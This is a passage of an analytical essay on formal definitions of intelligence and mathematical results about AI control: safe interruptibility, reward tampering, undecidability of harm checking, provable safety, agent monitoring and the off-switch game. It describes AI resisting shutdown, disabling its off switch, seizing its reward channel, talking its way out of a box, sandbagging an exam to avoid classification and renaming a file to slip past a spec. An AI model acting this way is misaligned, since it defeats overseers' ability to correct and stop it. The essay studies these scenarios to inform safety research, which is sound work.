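|---|---|---|
| First machine | 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/16 = 0.2375 | 0.3 × 1/4 + 0.8 × 1/16 = 0.125 |
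| Second machine | 0.9 × 1/16 + 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.10625 | 0.3 × 1/16 + 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.21875 |

A is more intelligent according to the first machine and B according to the second, though neither agent has changed.

The choice of reference machine can change weights by a large factor, although mathematicians often regard it as harmless because any universal computer can imitate any other using a translation program. Changing machines lengthens the shortest description of anything by at most the length of the translator. But each added bit halves a weight, so even a 20-bit translator allows weights to change by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

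Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how large the effect can be, using scores between 0 and 1. If AIXI's first action is "left", whatever reference machine it was built with, the weights can be chosen to give 99.9 per cent of the total to an environment where "left" leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts with "right" and acts at random from then on scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any policy a computer can follow, including doing nothing, there are weights under which hardly any agent scores higher.

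Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the reference machines behind such weights are unnatural choices, but nobody has found a satisfactory test of which machines are natural. One proposal is to accept only machines that need short translators to and from a standard one. People would still have to choose the standard, and the test may not exclude much. In one of Leike and Hutter's constructions, a rigged machine can imitate the ordinary one with only 10 extra bits when the permitted error is one in a thousand. In 2010, Markus Müller looked for a stable way to weight machines by how easily they simulate each other, but found that no such weighting exists.

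This is a worse problem for a single scale of intelligence than the one Chalmers raised about logarithms, because changing the reference machine can change which of two machines is ahead, while taking logarithms changes only how far apart they are. Two governments could therefore sign the same formula and disagree about which machines it prohibits. They could avoid this by naming a reference machine in the treaty, much as countries once agreed to use a particular metal bar as the metre. The threshold would then have a definite meaning, but only because the parties had stipulated it.

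Even if researchers agreed on a reference machine, the score might not measure what people fear. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that some agents do better than AIXI on Earth because they start with much knowledge about it. Google's driving system, for example, would drive a car better than AIXI but do worse in environments unrelated to driving. A machine built only for sabotage could likewise be dangerous despite a low universal score.

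### Interrupting an ideal agent

The mathematics has been more useful for proving results about control than for ranking machines. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, consider a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and an operator then has to switch the robot off and carry it indoors, so it gets no reward. The robot may learn from this to stay inside, treating the interruptions as part of the task even though its owners never meant them to be. A smarter robot might learn to disable the off switch.

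Orseau and Armstrong want an agent that neither avoids interruptions nor seeks them. They define an agent as safely interruptible if, however often people interrupt it, it eventually learns to behave as well as if it expected no further interruptions. They partly achieve this by redefining an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's choice of action. When the operator presses the button, stopping looks to the agent like its own decision.

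Whether this is enough depends on how the agent learns. In one of their examples, a reward loses half its value with each step of delay. The agent can stay where it is and get a reward of 0.9 at every step, or take a route that gives a reward of 1 at every step but passes through a place where people may interrupt it. An interrupted step gives 0. Without interruptions, the route is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or 2, against 1.8 for staying. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, the route is worth less than 1.75. An agent that takes the interruptions into account will therefore stay where nobody can interrupt it, while an agent that ignores them will take the route.

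Q-learning, a standard learning method, ignores interruptions. It estimates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will take the best available action next, even if an operator forces it to do something else. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action the agent actually takes next, so interruptions affect what it learns. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under standard assumptions and that Sarsa is not. They repair Sarsa by making it learn from the action it would have chosen without the interruption.

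Orseau and Armstrong then ask whether an ideal agent can also be safely interruptible. They use an agent that Tor Lattimore and Hutter defined in 2011 for computable environments that involve no chance. This agent keeps a list of possible models of its environment, acts on the first one that fits everything it has seen, and sometimes tries random actions for a while in case that model is wrong. Like AIXI, it cannot run on any computer. They chose it over AIXI because AIXI's optimality depends on its initial weights, as Leike and Hutter had shown, and because AIXI explores too little to be sure of learning the best behaviour. They prove that a slightly modified version of the agent is safely interruptible, and offer this as a counterexample to the fear that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down.

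The result concerns average performance in the very long run, so it allows serious mistakes along the way. The proof also requires the button to fail sometimes, because an agent that people always stopped in certain situations might never learn what to do there. At step t, the chance that pressing the button works is at most 1 − 1/log(t + 1). At that rate, the button becomes 90 per cent reliable after about 22,000 steps and 99 per cent reliable after about 10<sup>43</sup>. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether reliability can rise faster. They also say that interruptions the agent knows about in advance, such as one at two o'clock every morning, may need a completely different solution. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, the approximate version of safe interruptibility can likewise fail if the agent knows beforehand whether someone will interrupt it.

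An agent that is indifferent to its shutdown button also has no reason to protect it, and might break it while doing something else. Partly for reasons like this, the legal paper *The Law of Stop* (2026) recommends external safeguards that do not depend on the agent's cooperation, and permissions that limit what the agent can do before anyone needs to stop it. The paper also reports a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that an ordinary scale of rewards cannot express a rule that an agent must never disobey a shutdown command. The penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward, so designers would have to rank the stop command above every other goal.

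Orseau and Armstrong needed exact definitions of an agent, an environment, an optimal policy and an interruption, but none of their theorems uses the universal intelligence score. Their result supports the view that people can specify a form of control without first defining intelligence. However, they could not have stated it for an agent of unlimited ability without the mathematical framework that Hutter developed as part of a theory of universal intelligence.

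### An agent that interferes with its reward

Orseau and Armstrong assume that people have already designed the right reward function. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would still have a reason to take over whatever delivers the reward.

Their main example is a box that somehow displays how good the state of the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. After some experience, the agent's data fit two hypotheses equally well, that its reward is the number on the box and that its reward is the number the camera sees. To find out which is right, the agent can hold a piece of paper with a 1 written on it in front of the camera. The reward rises to 1 whatever the box displays, so the second hypothesis is right. The agent's best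 plan is then to keep the paper in place and prevent anyone from removing it.

The argument depends on six assumptions, which in simplified form are:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about its environment.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and probably acts rationally on them.
3. It probably has no strong initial bias towards the hypothesis that its reward depends on the world, as opposed to the signal.
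4. An experiment to distinguish the two hypotheses costs it little.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough kinds of action available can probably manage it.
6. An advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in any contest that it is possible to win.

The last two make the agent's misbehavior dangerous to humans. In an article on The Decoder, Cohen and his co-authors conclude that deploying such an agent would probably be "incompatible with the continued survival of humanity". The agent could always make its reward a little more secure by using more energy to protect it. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, they expect the agent to outcompete people for resources and leave no energy for growing food.

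Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that the fifth assumption fails for a machine with few possible actions. For example, a program that can only output chess moves cannot hold up a piece of paper. This exception is less reassuring for a machine with internet access, which has many more possible actions.

A deeper objection is that a machine trained with rewards may not pursue rewards. Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* lists this among the questions Cohen discussed in an interview. Rewards make some behaviour more likely during training, but the trained machine may end up pursuing something that happened to coincide with the reward. Similarly, many people don't take a drug even though they know it would give them more pleasure than anything else they could do. The objection cannot apply to AIXI, which maximises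 reward by definition, but it does apply to a trained neural network, and no theorem about AIXI can establish how closely such a network resembles it.

*Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, a more hopeful paper that Hutter also co-wrote, with Everitt and colleagues, studies when an agent has an incentive to tamper with its reward. One remedy is to have the agent judge every plan by its current reward function. An agent that values clean floors would then see no benefit in rewriting its reward function to value dirty ones, because the floors would end up dirty. This works however capable the agent is, but the designers still have to give it a reward function that refers to the floors and not to a camera's picture of them.

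The third assumption can be challenged using Leike and Hutter's proofs. They use initial weights that make AIXI follow almost any chosen policy, because it expects a reward of 0 forever if it deviates. AIXI abandons the policy only if the reward it expects from continuing falls below a threshold, which the designer can set as low as they like. In principle, someone could choose weights that make AIXI leave the camera alone. But they would first have to specify a complete policy that people would be happy for AIXI to follow, which would already solve most of the specification problem.

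The two results about ideal agents also differ in what the agent can act on. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls agents like AIXI "dualistic" because they exist outside their environment and interact with it only through fixed channels. In Orseau and Armstrong's model, the interruption mechanism is part of the agent rather than the environment, so the agent cannot act on it. Cohen and colleagues place the machinery that delivers the reward inside the environment, where the agent can act on it. A real machine, its off switch and the wires that carry its reward are all part of the world.

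### Efficiency at learning, or a profile of abilities

Two later definitions do not require a sum over every computable environment. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. A system rates lower if it needed more built-in knowledge or practice to reach the same level of skill. Legg and Hutter's definition does not correct for built-in knowledge. They also reject measuring intelligence relative to computing resources, arguing that people would not call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

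*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten equally weighted broad abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, including mathematics, working memory, long-term memory and speed. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored a little under 60 per cent. Both did very badly at storing new long-term memories.

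A machine trained on every textbook would do well on Hendrycks's list, which credits knowledge regardless of how the machine acquired it, but Chollet's definition would count that training against it. Hendrycks's list is more useful for finding out what a machine can do today, while Chollet's definition is a better guide to how it might cope with a safeguard it has never seen.

The separate scores on Hendrycks's list are probably more informative to a controller than the total. A machine with full marks in nine abilities and zero in storing long-term memories would score 90 per cent, and so would a machine with 90 per cent in all ten. The first machine would have trouble carrying out a plan against its overseers over several months, unless it had a way to keep notes externally.

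### One model and two scores

The notebook also matters in practice. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a test of OpenAI's latest flagship model, released in September 2026. ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence. Its ARC-AGI-3 test consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all of them.

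Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another. The difference lies in the harness, the software that shows the model the state of the game and passes on its moves. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model, and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

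| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. TNW also admits that its own launch coverage misleadingly compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without mentioning that Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

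Efficiency, the other half of ARC Prize's definition, depends just as much on what the tester counts. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt as saying the model was "effectively reaching human parity". Counting energy would favour people, since ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to run a human brain through one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent, while Astra's run cost more than $17,000. Counting actions also leaves out everything Astra learned before the first game, which Chollet's definition would include.

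ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. It notes that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and goals, and it believes a future AGI should be able to solve them with the Standard harness. It will report scores from both harnesses from now on, because the Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies' models, while the adapter measures how well a model performs with the tools its maker built for it.

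A law that required safeguards for any model scoring above 80 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 would cover Astra with one harness and exempt it with the other. Chollet's definition does not determine which harness is correct, because the memory features could count as part of the system or as part of the test conditions. Lawmakers worried about what a model could do in use would have good reason to choose the higher score, since customers are likely to use the model with whatever features make it work best.

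## Proofs that cover every possible machine

A score for intelligence depends on choices such as the reference machine or the harness. Some mathematical results about control need no score, because they cover every program a computer could run, however intelligent. In the best known of these results, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no program can reliably tell which other programs will harm people.

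### The halting problem and the harm-checker

Their proof starts from a result about whether programs eventually stop. A program that counts down from ten to zero eventually stops, and one that keeps adding 1 runs forever. But nobody knows whether a program that searches for an odd perfect number, and stops when it finds one, will ever stop. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3, and nobody has established whether an odd one exists.

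In 1936 Turing proved that no single program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose such a program, Halt, existed. Someone could then write a program called Contrary that reads the text of any program, uses Halt to check whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. Now give Contrary its own text. If Halt outputs "it stops", Contrary runs forever. If Halt outputs "it runs forever", Contrary stops. Halt is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. Mathematicians call such a question undecidable.

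Alfonseca and colleagues reduce the problem of predicting harm to this one:

1. Suppose a program called Harm always says correctly whether a given program, with a given input, will harm humans.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
3. T runs in isolation and cannot hurt anyone, so HaltHarm harms people if T stops, and otherwise does not.
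4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether T stops.
5. T and I could be anything, so Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The proof depends very little on how its terms are defined. "Harm" can mean anything, as long as the machine can do at least one harmful thing in a finite time. Alfonseca and colleagues define a superintelligent machine only as a programmable machine that takes the state of the world as its input, can act on the world, and can run any program that any computer can run. Apart from its limited memory, a laptop connected to a robot arm fits this description, so the theorem applies to it as much as to a superintelligence.

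### What the theorem leaves open

Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. The second requirement makes the task impossible. A checker that approves only the programs it can prove harmless never approves a harmful one, but it also rejects some harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that people will have to accept some rate of error, however small, but with a cautious checker all the errors can be false alarms.

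Two later results concern these false alarms. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that no finite verifier, however much computing power it has, can certify every policy-compliant case once the cases are complex enough. The title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states a similar theorem about gatekeepers for AI agents. Neither result rules out a gatekeeper that certifies many useful programs.

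The theorem also doesn't rule out settling particular cases. Alfonseca and colleagues use the example of "busy beavers", which are simple programs that leave as many marks on a blank tape as any program of their size can before stopping. No general method can identify them. When the paper appeared, the best known program with five internal states left 4,098 marks after 47,176,870 steps, and there were about 40 other candidates that nobody could prove ran forever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge resolved the remaining cases and proved that no five-state program could beat the record.

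People can also restrict themselves to programs that are easy to check, as engineers do with the software that schedules trains. Alfonseca and colleagues think this cannot help with superintelligence, because a machine meant to deal with epidemics and poverty needs an unrestricted programming language and the whole world as its input. The first reason is weak. Programmers wrote seL4, the core of an operating system, in C, which can express any program, and still proved that it meets its specification. The need to take the whole world as input is a harder objection to answer.

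Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, draw a different lesson from the same mathematics. Because nobody can test an arbitrary model for alignment, they want designers to build alignment into the architecture and guarantee that the machine always stops after finitely many steps. That guarantee would remove the obstacle Turing found, but a machine can do a great deal of harm before it stops.

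### Whether anyone can recognise a superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues add that people may not know when a superintelligent machine has arrived. They rely on Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result from stopping to other kinds of behaviour. The theorem covers properties of what a program computes, meaning which outputs it gives for all possible inputs. They state it too broadly, as covering any property that some programs have and others lack. That would include having fewer than a thousand instructions, which anyone can check by counting.

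Superintelligence is such a property on many definitions. This matters for the recognition reading, on which people need a definition to tell when a machine has become dangerous. Even if researchers agreed on a perfect definition of superintelligence in terms of a program's behaviour, no procedure could apply it to every program.

A narrower definition avoids the problem. If a law defines a program as superintelligent when it scores at least 90 per cent on a particular three-hour exam, an inspector can run the program for three hours and mark the answers. Rice's theorem does not apply, because the exam has a fixed list of questions and a time limit. But a program capable of passing could deliberately give wrong answers to avoid being classified as superintelligent.

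### Yampolskiy's case against control

Yampolskiy (2022) makes a broader argument in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*. He asks how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. He accepts that people fully control a program that plays noughts and crosses, but he considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He describes four kinds of control, from literal obedience to letting the machine decide, and argues that none can guarantee both safety and control.

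He offers a paradox against explicit control, or literal obedience. Someone gives the machine the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order. The logic is sound and has the same structure as the Contrary program, but it shows only that nothing can obey every order a person can put into words. The order "Stop!" involves no such paradox, and a lift without a "disobey" button can still be under control. In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy themselves describe the result as proven "under degenerate conditions". They note that it applies just as well to humans who take orders, and even to people's control over themselves.

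Yampolskiy's argument about delegated control is different because it concerns values and personal identity. Yudkowsky once proposed that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together. Yampolskiy replies that the machine would then serve an imaginary later humanity, whose values people today might find repellent, and that it would have to alter or replace the people who exist now. This may be a good reason to reject the proposal, but the argument depends on how far the machine extrapolates and how quickly it acts.

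Yampolskiy deals with implicit and aligned control more briefly. He places them between the two extremes and says that each trades some safety for some control. He also draws curves in which control falls and autonomy rises as a machine becomes more capable, but he doesn't derive them from a theorem or from data.

The rest of his case consists of impossibility results from other fields, mostly in the form of quotations, which he admits he had to "cherry-pick". One is the Good Regulator Theorem, in which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved that any regulator which is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy infers that people cannot control a superintelligence because they cannot model one. The theorem does not prove this because, as Brcic and Yampolskiy point out, it is about optimal regulators, and a regulator can be good enough without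 being optimal.

Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey separates the proofs from the conjectures. It lists the result of Alfonseca and colleagues as proven, and the claim that people cannot interrupt an intelligent agent as an open question. A third claim, that people cannot precisely predict what a superhuman machine will do, has a proof that depends on an unstated definition of "superhuman". The missing definition matters here because without it nobody can tell which machines the proof covers.

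The survey concludes that the deductive results rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security. Yampolskiy thinks this settles the question, because he believes there is no partial safety when human existence is at stake. That is a judgement about acceptable risk, and the theorems do not support it. A one-in-ten chance of extinction and a one-in-a-billion chance both rule out a guarantee of safety, but most people would treat them differently.

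### Uncontrollable by definition

Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, tries to reach Yampolskiy's conclusion from definitions alone. In shortened form, the argument is:

1. A superintelligent machine is, by definition, more intelligent than every human.
2. If humans solved the control problem, at least one human could limit what the machine does.
3. Anyone who limits what a superintelligent machine does is at least as intelligent as the machine.

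The conclusion is that humans cannot solve the control problem in any possible world, because a human who solved it would be at least as intelligent as the machine, which contradicts the first premise.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but only the first premise comes from the definition of superintelligence that Rudnick takes from Bostrom. The third is a claim about what it takes to limit something, and people who hope to control such machines deny it. Someone could add it to the definition, so that a machine counts as truly superintelligent only if nothing less intelligent can limit it. A machine that outdid every scientist but stopped when someone pressed a button would then not count. The conclusion would be true, but we couldn't infer anything from it about the machines that companies build.

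Rudnick recognizes that the third premise is false as a general rule. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* is much less intelligent than an ant, yet it infects ants and makes them climb and bite a leaf, where it grows out of their bodies. Rudnick therefore restricts the premise to superintelligent machines. He says it is unknown why they should be different, but suggests that there may be a threshold of intelligence beyond which the fungus's method no longer works.

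Rudnick gives two supporting examples. In the first, Yudkowsky played a superintelligence locked in a box and talked to a human gatekeeper by text. The gatekeeper would have earned $10 for keeping him in, but in both games Rudnick describes, the gatekeeper let him out. This is evidence that talking to a confined machine is risky, though two games between people cannot prove a claim about all possible worlds. In the second example, Rudnick compares control to a fair game of chess against AlphaZero, a program that no human can beat.

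However, chess is an equal contest only from its usual starting position. A beginner who has a king and queen against AlphaZero's lone king, moves first and knows the standard method will win from almost any position, even though the rules are the same and AlphaZero is far better at chess. People who build a machine likewise have some control over the starting position.

Rudnick also considers a case where people give a machine a goal before it becomes superintelligent, and it keeps the goal afterwards. He calls this "insignificant" control. Control is significant, in his sense, if the limit exists because people imposed it and lasts as long as the machine does. The machine might change its goal, or a cosmic ray might flip a bit in its memory, so nobody can be sure that the goal will last. But a cosmic ray can also flip a bit in a pocket calculator, so by this standard nobody has significant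 control of a calculator. Even a being more intelligent than the machine would lack significant control of it. Rudnick therefore ends up claiming only that people cannot be certain a limit will last, which is much weaker than his original claim that they cannot limit a superintelligence.

The result of a more mathematical paper also depends heavily on its definitions. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is safe, and an AGI if it always matches or exceeds human capability. They prove that no system can have all three properties. The words "never" and "always" make the definitions strict enough for a proof, but most people would require less of a safe or intelligent machine.

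### Guarantees against any attacker

Cryptographers routinely design codes that a cleverer opponent cannot break. A typical code uses a 128-bit key, so there are about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible keys. A computer that tried a billion billion keys every second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all.

An intelligent attacker would look for a shortcut, so cryptographers want a proof that covers shortcuts too. They specify what the attacker can see, how much computing it can do and what would count as breaking the code. Then they try to show that every attacker within those bounds has almost no chance of success. In 1979 Michael Rabin published a code for which any method of recovering the messages could also be used to factor large numbers, which means finding two primes given only their product. The proof is a reduction, like the proof about Harm, but here the difficulty of the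 underlying problem protects people.

Rabin's proof holds for an attacker of any intelligence, and nobody had to define intelligence to write it. But it depends on the unproven hardness assumption that no one can factor large numbers quickly. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quick way to factor them on a quantum computer. A superintelligent mathematician might find one for ordinary computers, in which case Rabin's theorem would still be true but would no longer protect anybody.

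One kind of code needs no such assumption. If the key is random, used only once and as long as the message, an intercepted three-letter word could equally well be "yes", "cat" or any other three letters, and no amount of computing can reveal which. The proof covers only attacks on the code, not a machine persuading a clerk to read out the key.

### Requiring a proof from the machine

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want to extend this kind of security from codes to AI. Their central idea is that no machine, however intelligent, can "do what is provably impossible". They propose that powerful hardware should run only programs that come with a proof that they meet a specification. A machine for making DNA, for example, would not start without a proof that its product is safe.

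The proposal relies on the fact that proofs can be very hard to find but are easy to check. One checker for Metamath, a system that can express nearly all of mathematics, is only 300 lines long. An untrusted AI could therefore write both the program and the proof, as long as people kept control of the checker and the specification. Like the cautious gatekeeper, the hardware does not run unproven programs, so it never has to decide whether they are safe. The theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues therefore does not rule out the proposal.

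Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proof is the only path to control. Computers have a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful enough machine may find. The first step is correct, because checking every state would in principle either prove the property or reveal a violation. (For the same reason, the halting problem is decidable for a computer with a fixed memory.) But a computer with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A system may therefore be safe even if its proof is too long for anyone to write down, so the lack of a known proof does not show that there is a flaw.

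Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect the programs that pass to be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. AI systems would first have to turn what a network has learned into ordinary code. The two researchers acknowledge that this might take an AI as capable as the ones people want to control, in which case the method would be ready too late.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of methods with three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a probability, so it is less demanding than Tegmark and Omohundro's proofs. Suppose the verifier has proved a plan safe, but the world model has up to a one-in-a-million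 chance of being wrong at each step. Over 1,000 steps, the plan is safe with a probability of at least 0.999999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 99.9 per cent. If the chance of error is one in a thousand per step, the guarantee falls to about 37 per cent.

None of the three parts refers to intelligence. But Dalrymple and colleagues would put the burden of proof on developers only for systems above certain thresholds of risk or capability, so somebody would still have to judge which systems exceed them.

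### Defining harm and modelling the world

The most common objection is that these methods move the difficulty elsewhere. People no longer have to define intelligence, but they have to define harm and describe the world accurately enough for a proof about the description to apply to the world itself.

Some specifications are easy to write, such as Tegmark and Omohundro's example that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They put off the question of how to specify "don't drive humanity extinct". Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm can depend on almost anything about the person who follows it, and people will sometimes disagree about whether anyone was harmed. The designers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. The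 specification at the top of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale encodes everything humans might want in every context, and is much harder to write than a definition of intelligence.

As for the world model, the essay *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* points out that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules people would lack accurate data about the starting conditions. The speaker in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* says that modelling human biology well enough for such proofs would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), an earlier version of Yampolskiy's paper, quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's warning that a proof of safety could become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories.

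Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated much of this. A world model can include its own uncertainty, and it can allow for several things a person might do without predicting which. For example, a self-driving car would have to be safe whether or not a pedestrian steps off the kerb. But if the model allows pedestrians to leap in front of the car at any moment, no moving car can be proved safe. They also argue that if a machine can reliably carry out complicated plans, its world must be predictable enough to model. This is only partly convincing, because a guarantee has to cover every plan an attacker might try, and the attacker needs only one that works. Their best reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and using a world model at least makes them explicit.

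More recent work has clarified the task but has not completed it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research priority, but says that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct". It also identifies a limit to turning a machine's knowledge into verified code, just as a physicist can write a program that steers a rocket but not one that recognises her mother the way her brain does. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents should learn world models that people can analyse formally, and that agents should correct these models as they go. Parts of this already work, such as measuring how far a simplified model departs from the detailed one, but the full proposal is still a research plan.

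A narrower approach avoids modelling most of the world. *Containment Verification* (2026) proves properties of the software between an AI model and everything it can act on, so the guarantee holds regardless of the model's goals. The guarantee covers only rules that designers can express in terms of actions and the system's state. They could forbid an agent from deleting files outside one folder, but not from giving misleading advice. The proof is also limited to a mathematical description of the software, which leaves out timing and hardware faults.

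*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies of agents built on language models, finds that writing the specification is still a bottleneck. Software that translates ordinary English into formal rules usually produces well-formed rules but often gets the meaning wrong. A firm that says "never send the client list outside the company" might get a valid proof that the agent never sends a file named "client list", but the agent could still rename the file and send it. The most mature method is to monitor an agent while it runs. It is the only method that companies have demonstrably used, but it gives guarantees only one or a few steps ahead. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, a monitor blocked most of the individually unsafe actions, but the agents still did not reliably finish their tasks safely.

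## Control as a game between a human and a machine

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what somebody else chooses, can describe both a machine and the person who oversees it. A proof about the machine's software has little to do with that person. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used game theory to study when a robot would have a reason not to disable the switch that a human can use to turn it off.

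A robot can resist shutdown just because it has a job to finish, even if it has no survival instinct. Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it can't do once it is switched off.

### The off-switch game

Suppose a robot is considering one action, such as booking a hotel for its owner. The action has a value U to her, which is positive if she would be glad of it and negative if she would regret it. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for her, but it doesn't know U, because she could not write down everything she wants. It has only probabilities to go on. It moves first and has three options:

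- It can act at once, bypassing the off switch. The owner gets U.
- It can switch itself off. The owner gets 0.
- It can defer, which means announcing the action and waiting. The owner gets U if she lets the robot go ahead and 0 if she switches it off.

If the owner always judges correctly, she lets the robot go ahead when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative. Deferring therefore gives her whichever is larger, U or 0. Acting gives her U and switching off gives her 0, so neither can ever do better than deferring. What holds in every case also holds on average:

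E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

E stands for the average over the robot's probabilities. The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the best the robot can do without asking. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Even a robot that is 99.9 per cent sure gains a little by waiting, because the model has no penalty for waiting.

The result depends on the robot treating the owner's decision as information about what she wants. A lightning strike could also switch the robot off, but it would be no more likely when the robot's action was bad. A robot that believed the same of its owner's decision would gain nothing by waiting for her. Orseau and Armstrong instead changed how an agent learns so that interruptions would not affect what it learned.

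The derivation doesn't refer to the robot's intelligence, so the result holds for a robot of any ability that meets the assumptions. But the result also assumes that the owner always judges correctly, which few owners do.

### A human who makes mistakes

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise. The owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad.

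If the robot acts without asking, the average result is 10p − 10(1 − p), or 10(2p − 1). If it defers, there are two ways to get a result other than 0. The action may be good and the owner may rightly allow it, which has probability p(1 − e). Or it may be bad and she may wrongly allow it, which has probability (1 − p)e. The average result of deferring is

10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

Deferring beats acting if p − e is greater than 2p − 1, which means that e must be less than 1 − p. (This is the comparison that matters when p is at least one half. When p is lower, the robot would rather switch itself off than act, and deferring beats switching off if e is less than p.)

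| | Robot 60% sure | Robot 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| Defers to an owner who never errs | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| Defers to an owner who errs 5% of the time | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| Defers to an owner who errs 20% of the time | 4.0 | 7.5 |
| Defers to an owner who errs 45% of the time | 1.5 | 5.0 |

The robot defers only to an owner who is less likely to be wrong than it is. If it is 95 per cent sure that acting is right, it will defer only to an owner who errs less than 5 per cent of the time. Ability therefore matters for control, but only as reliability on that one decision, and the robot may be worse than its owner at everything else. Comparing the two requires estimates of their error rates, but not a general definition of intelligence.

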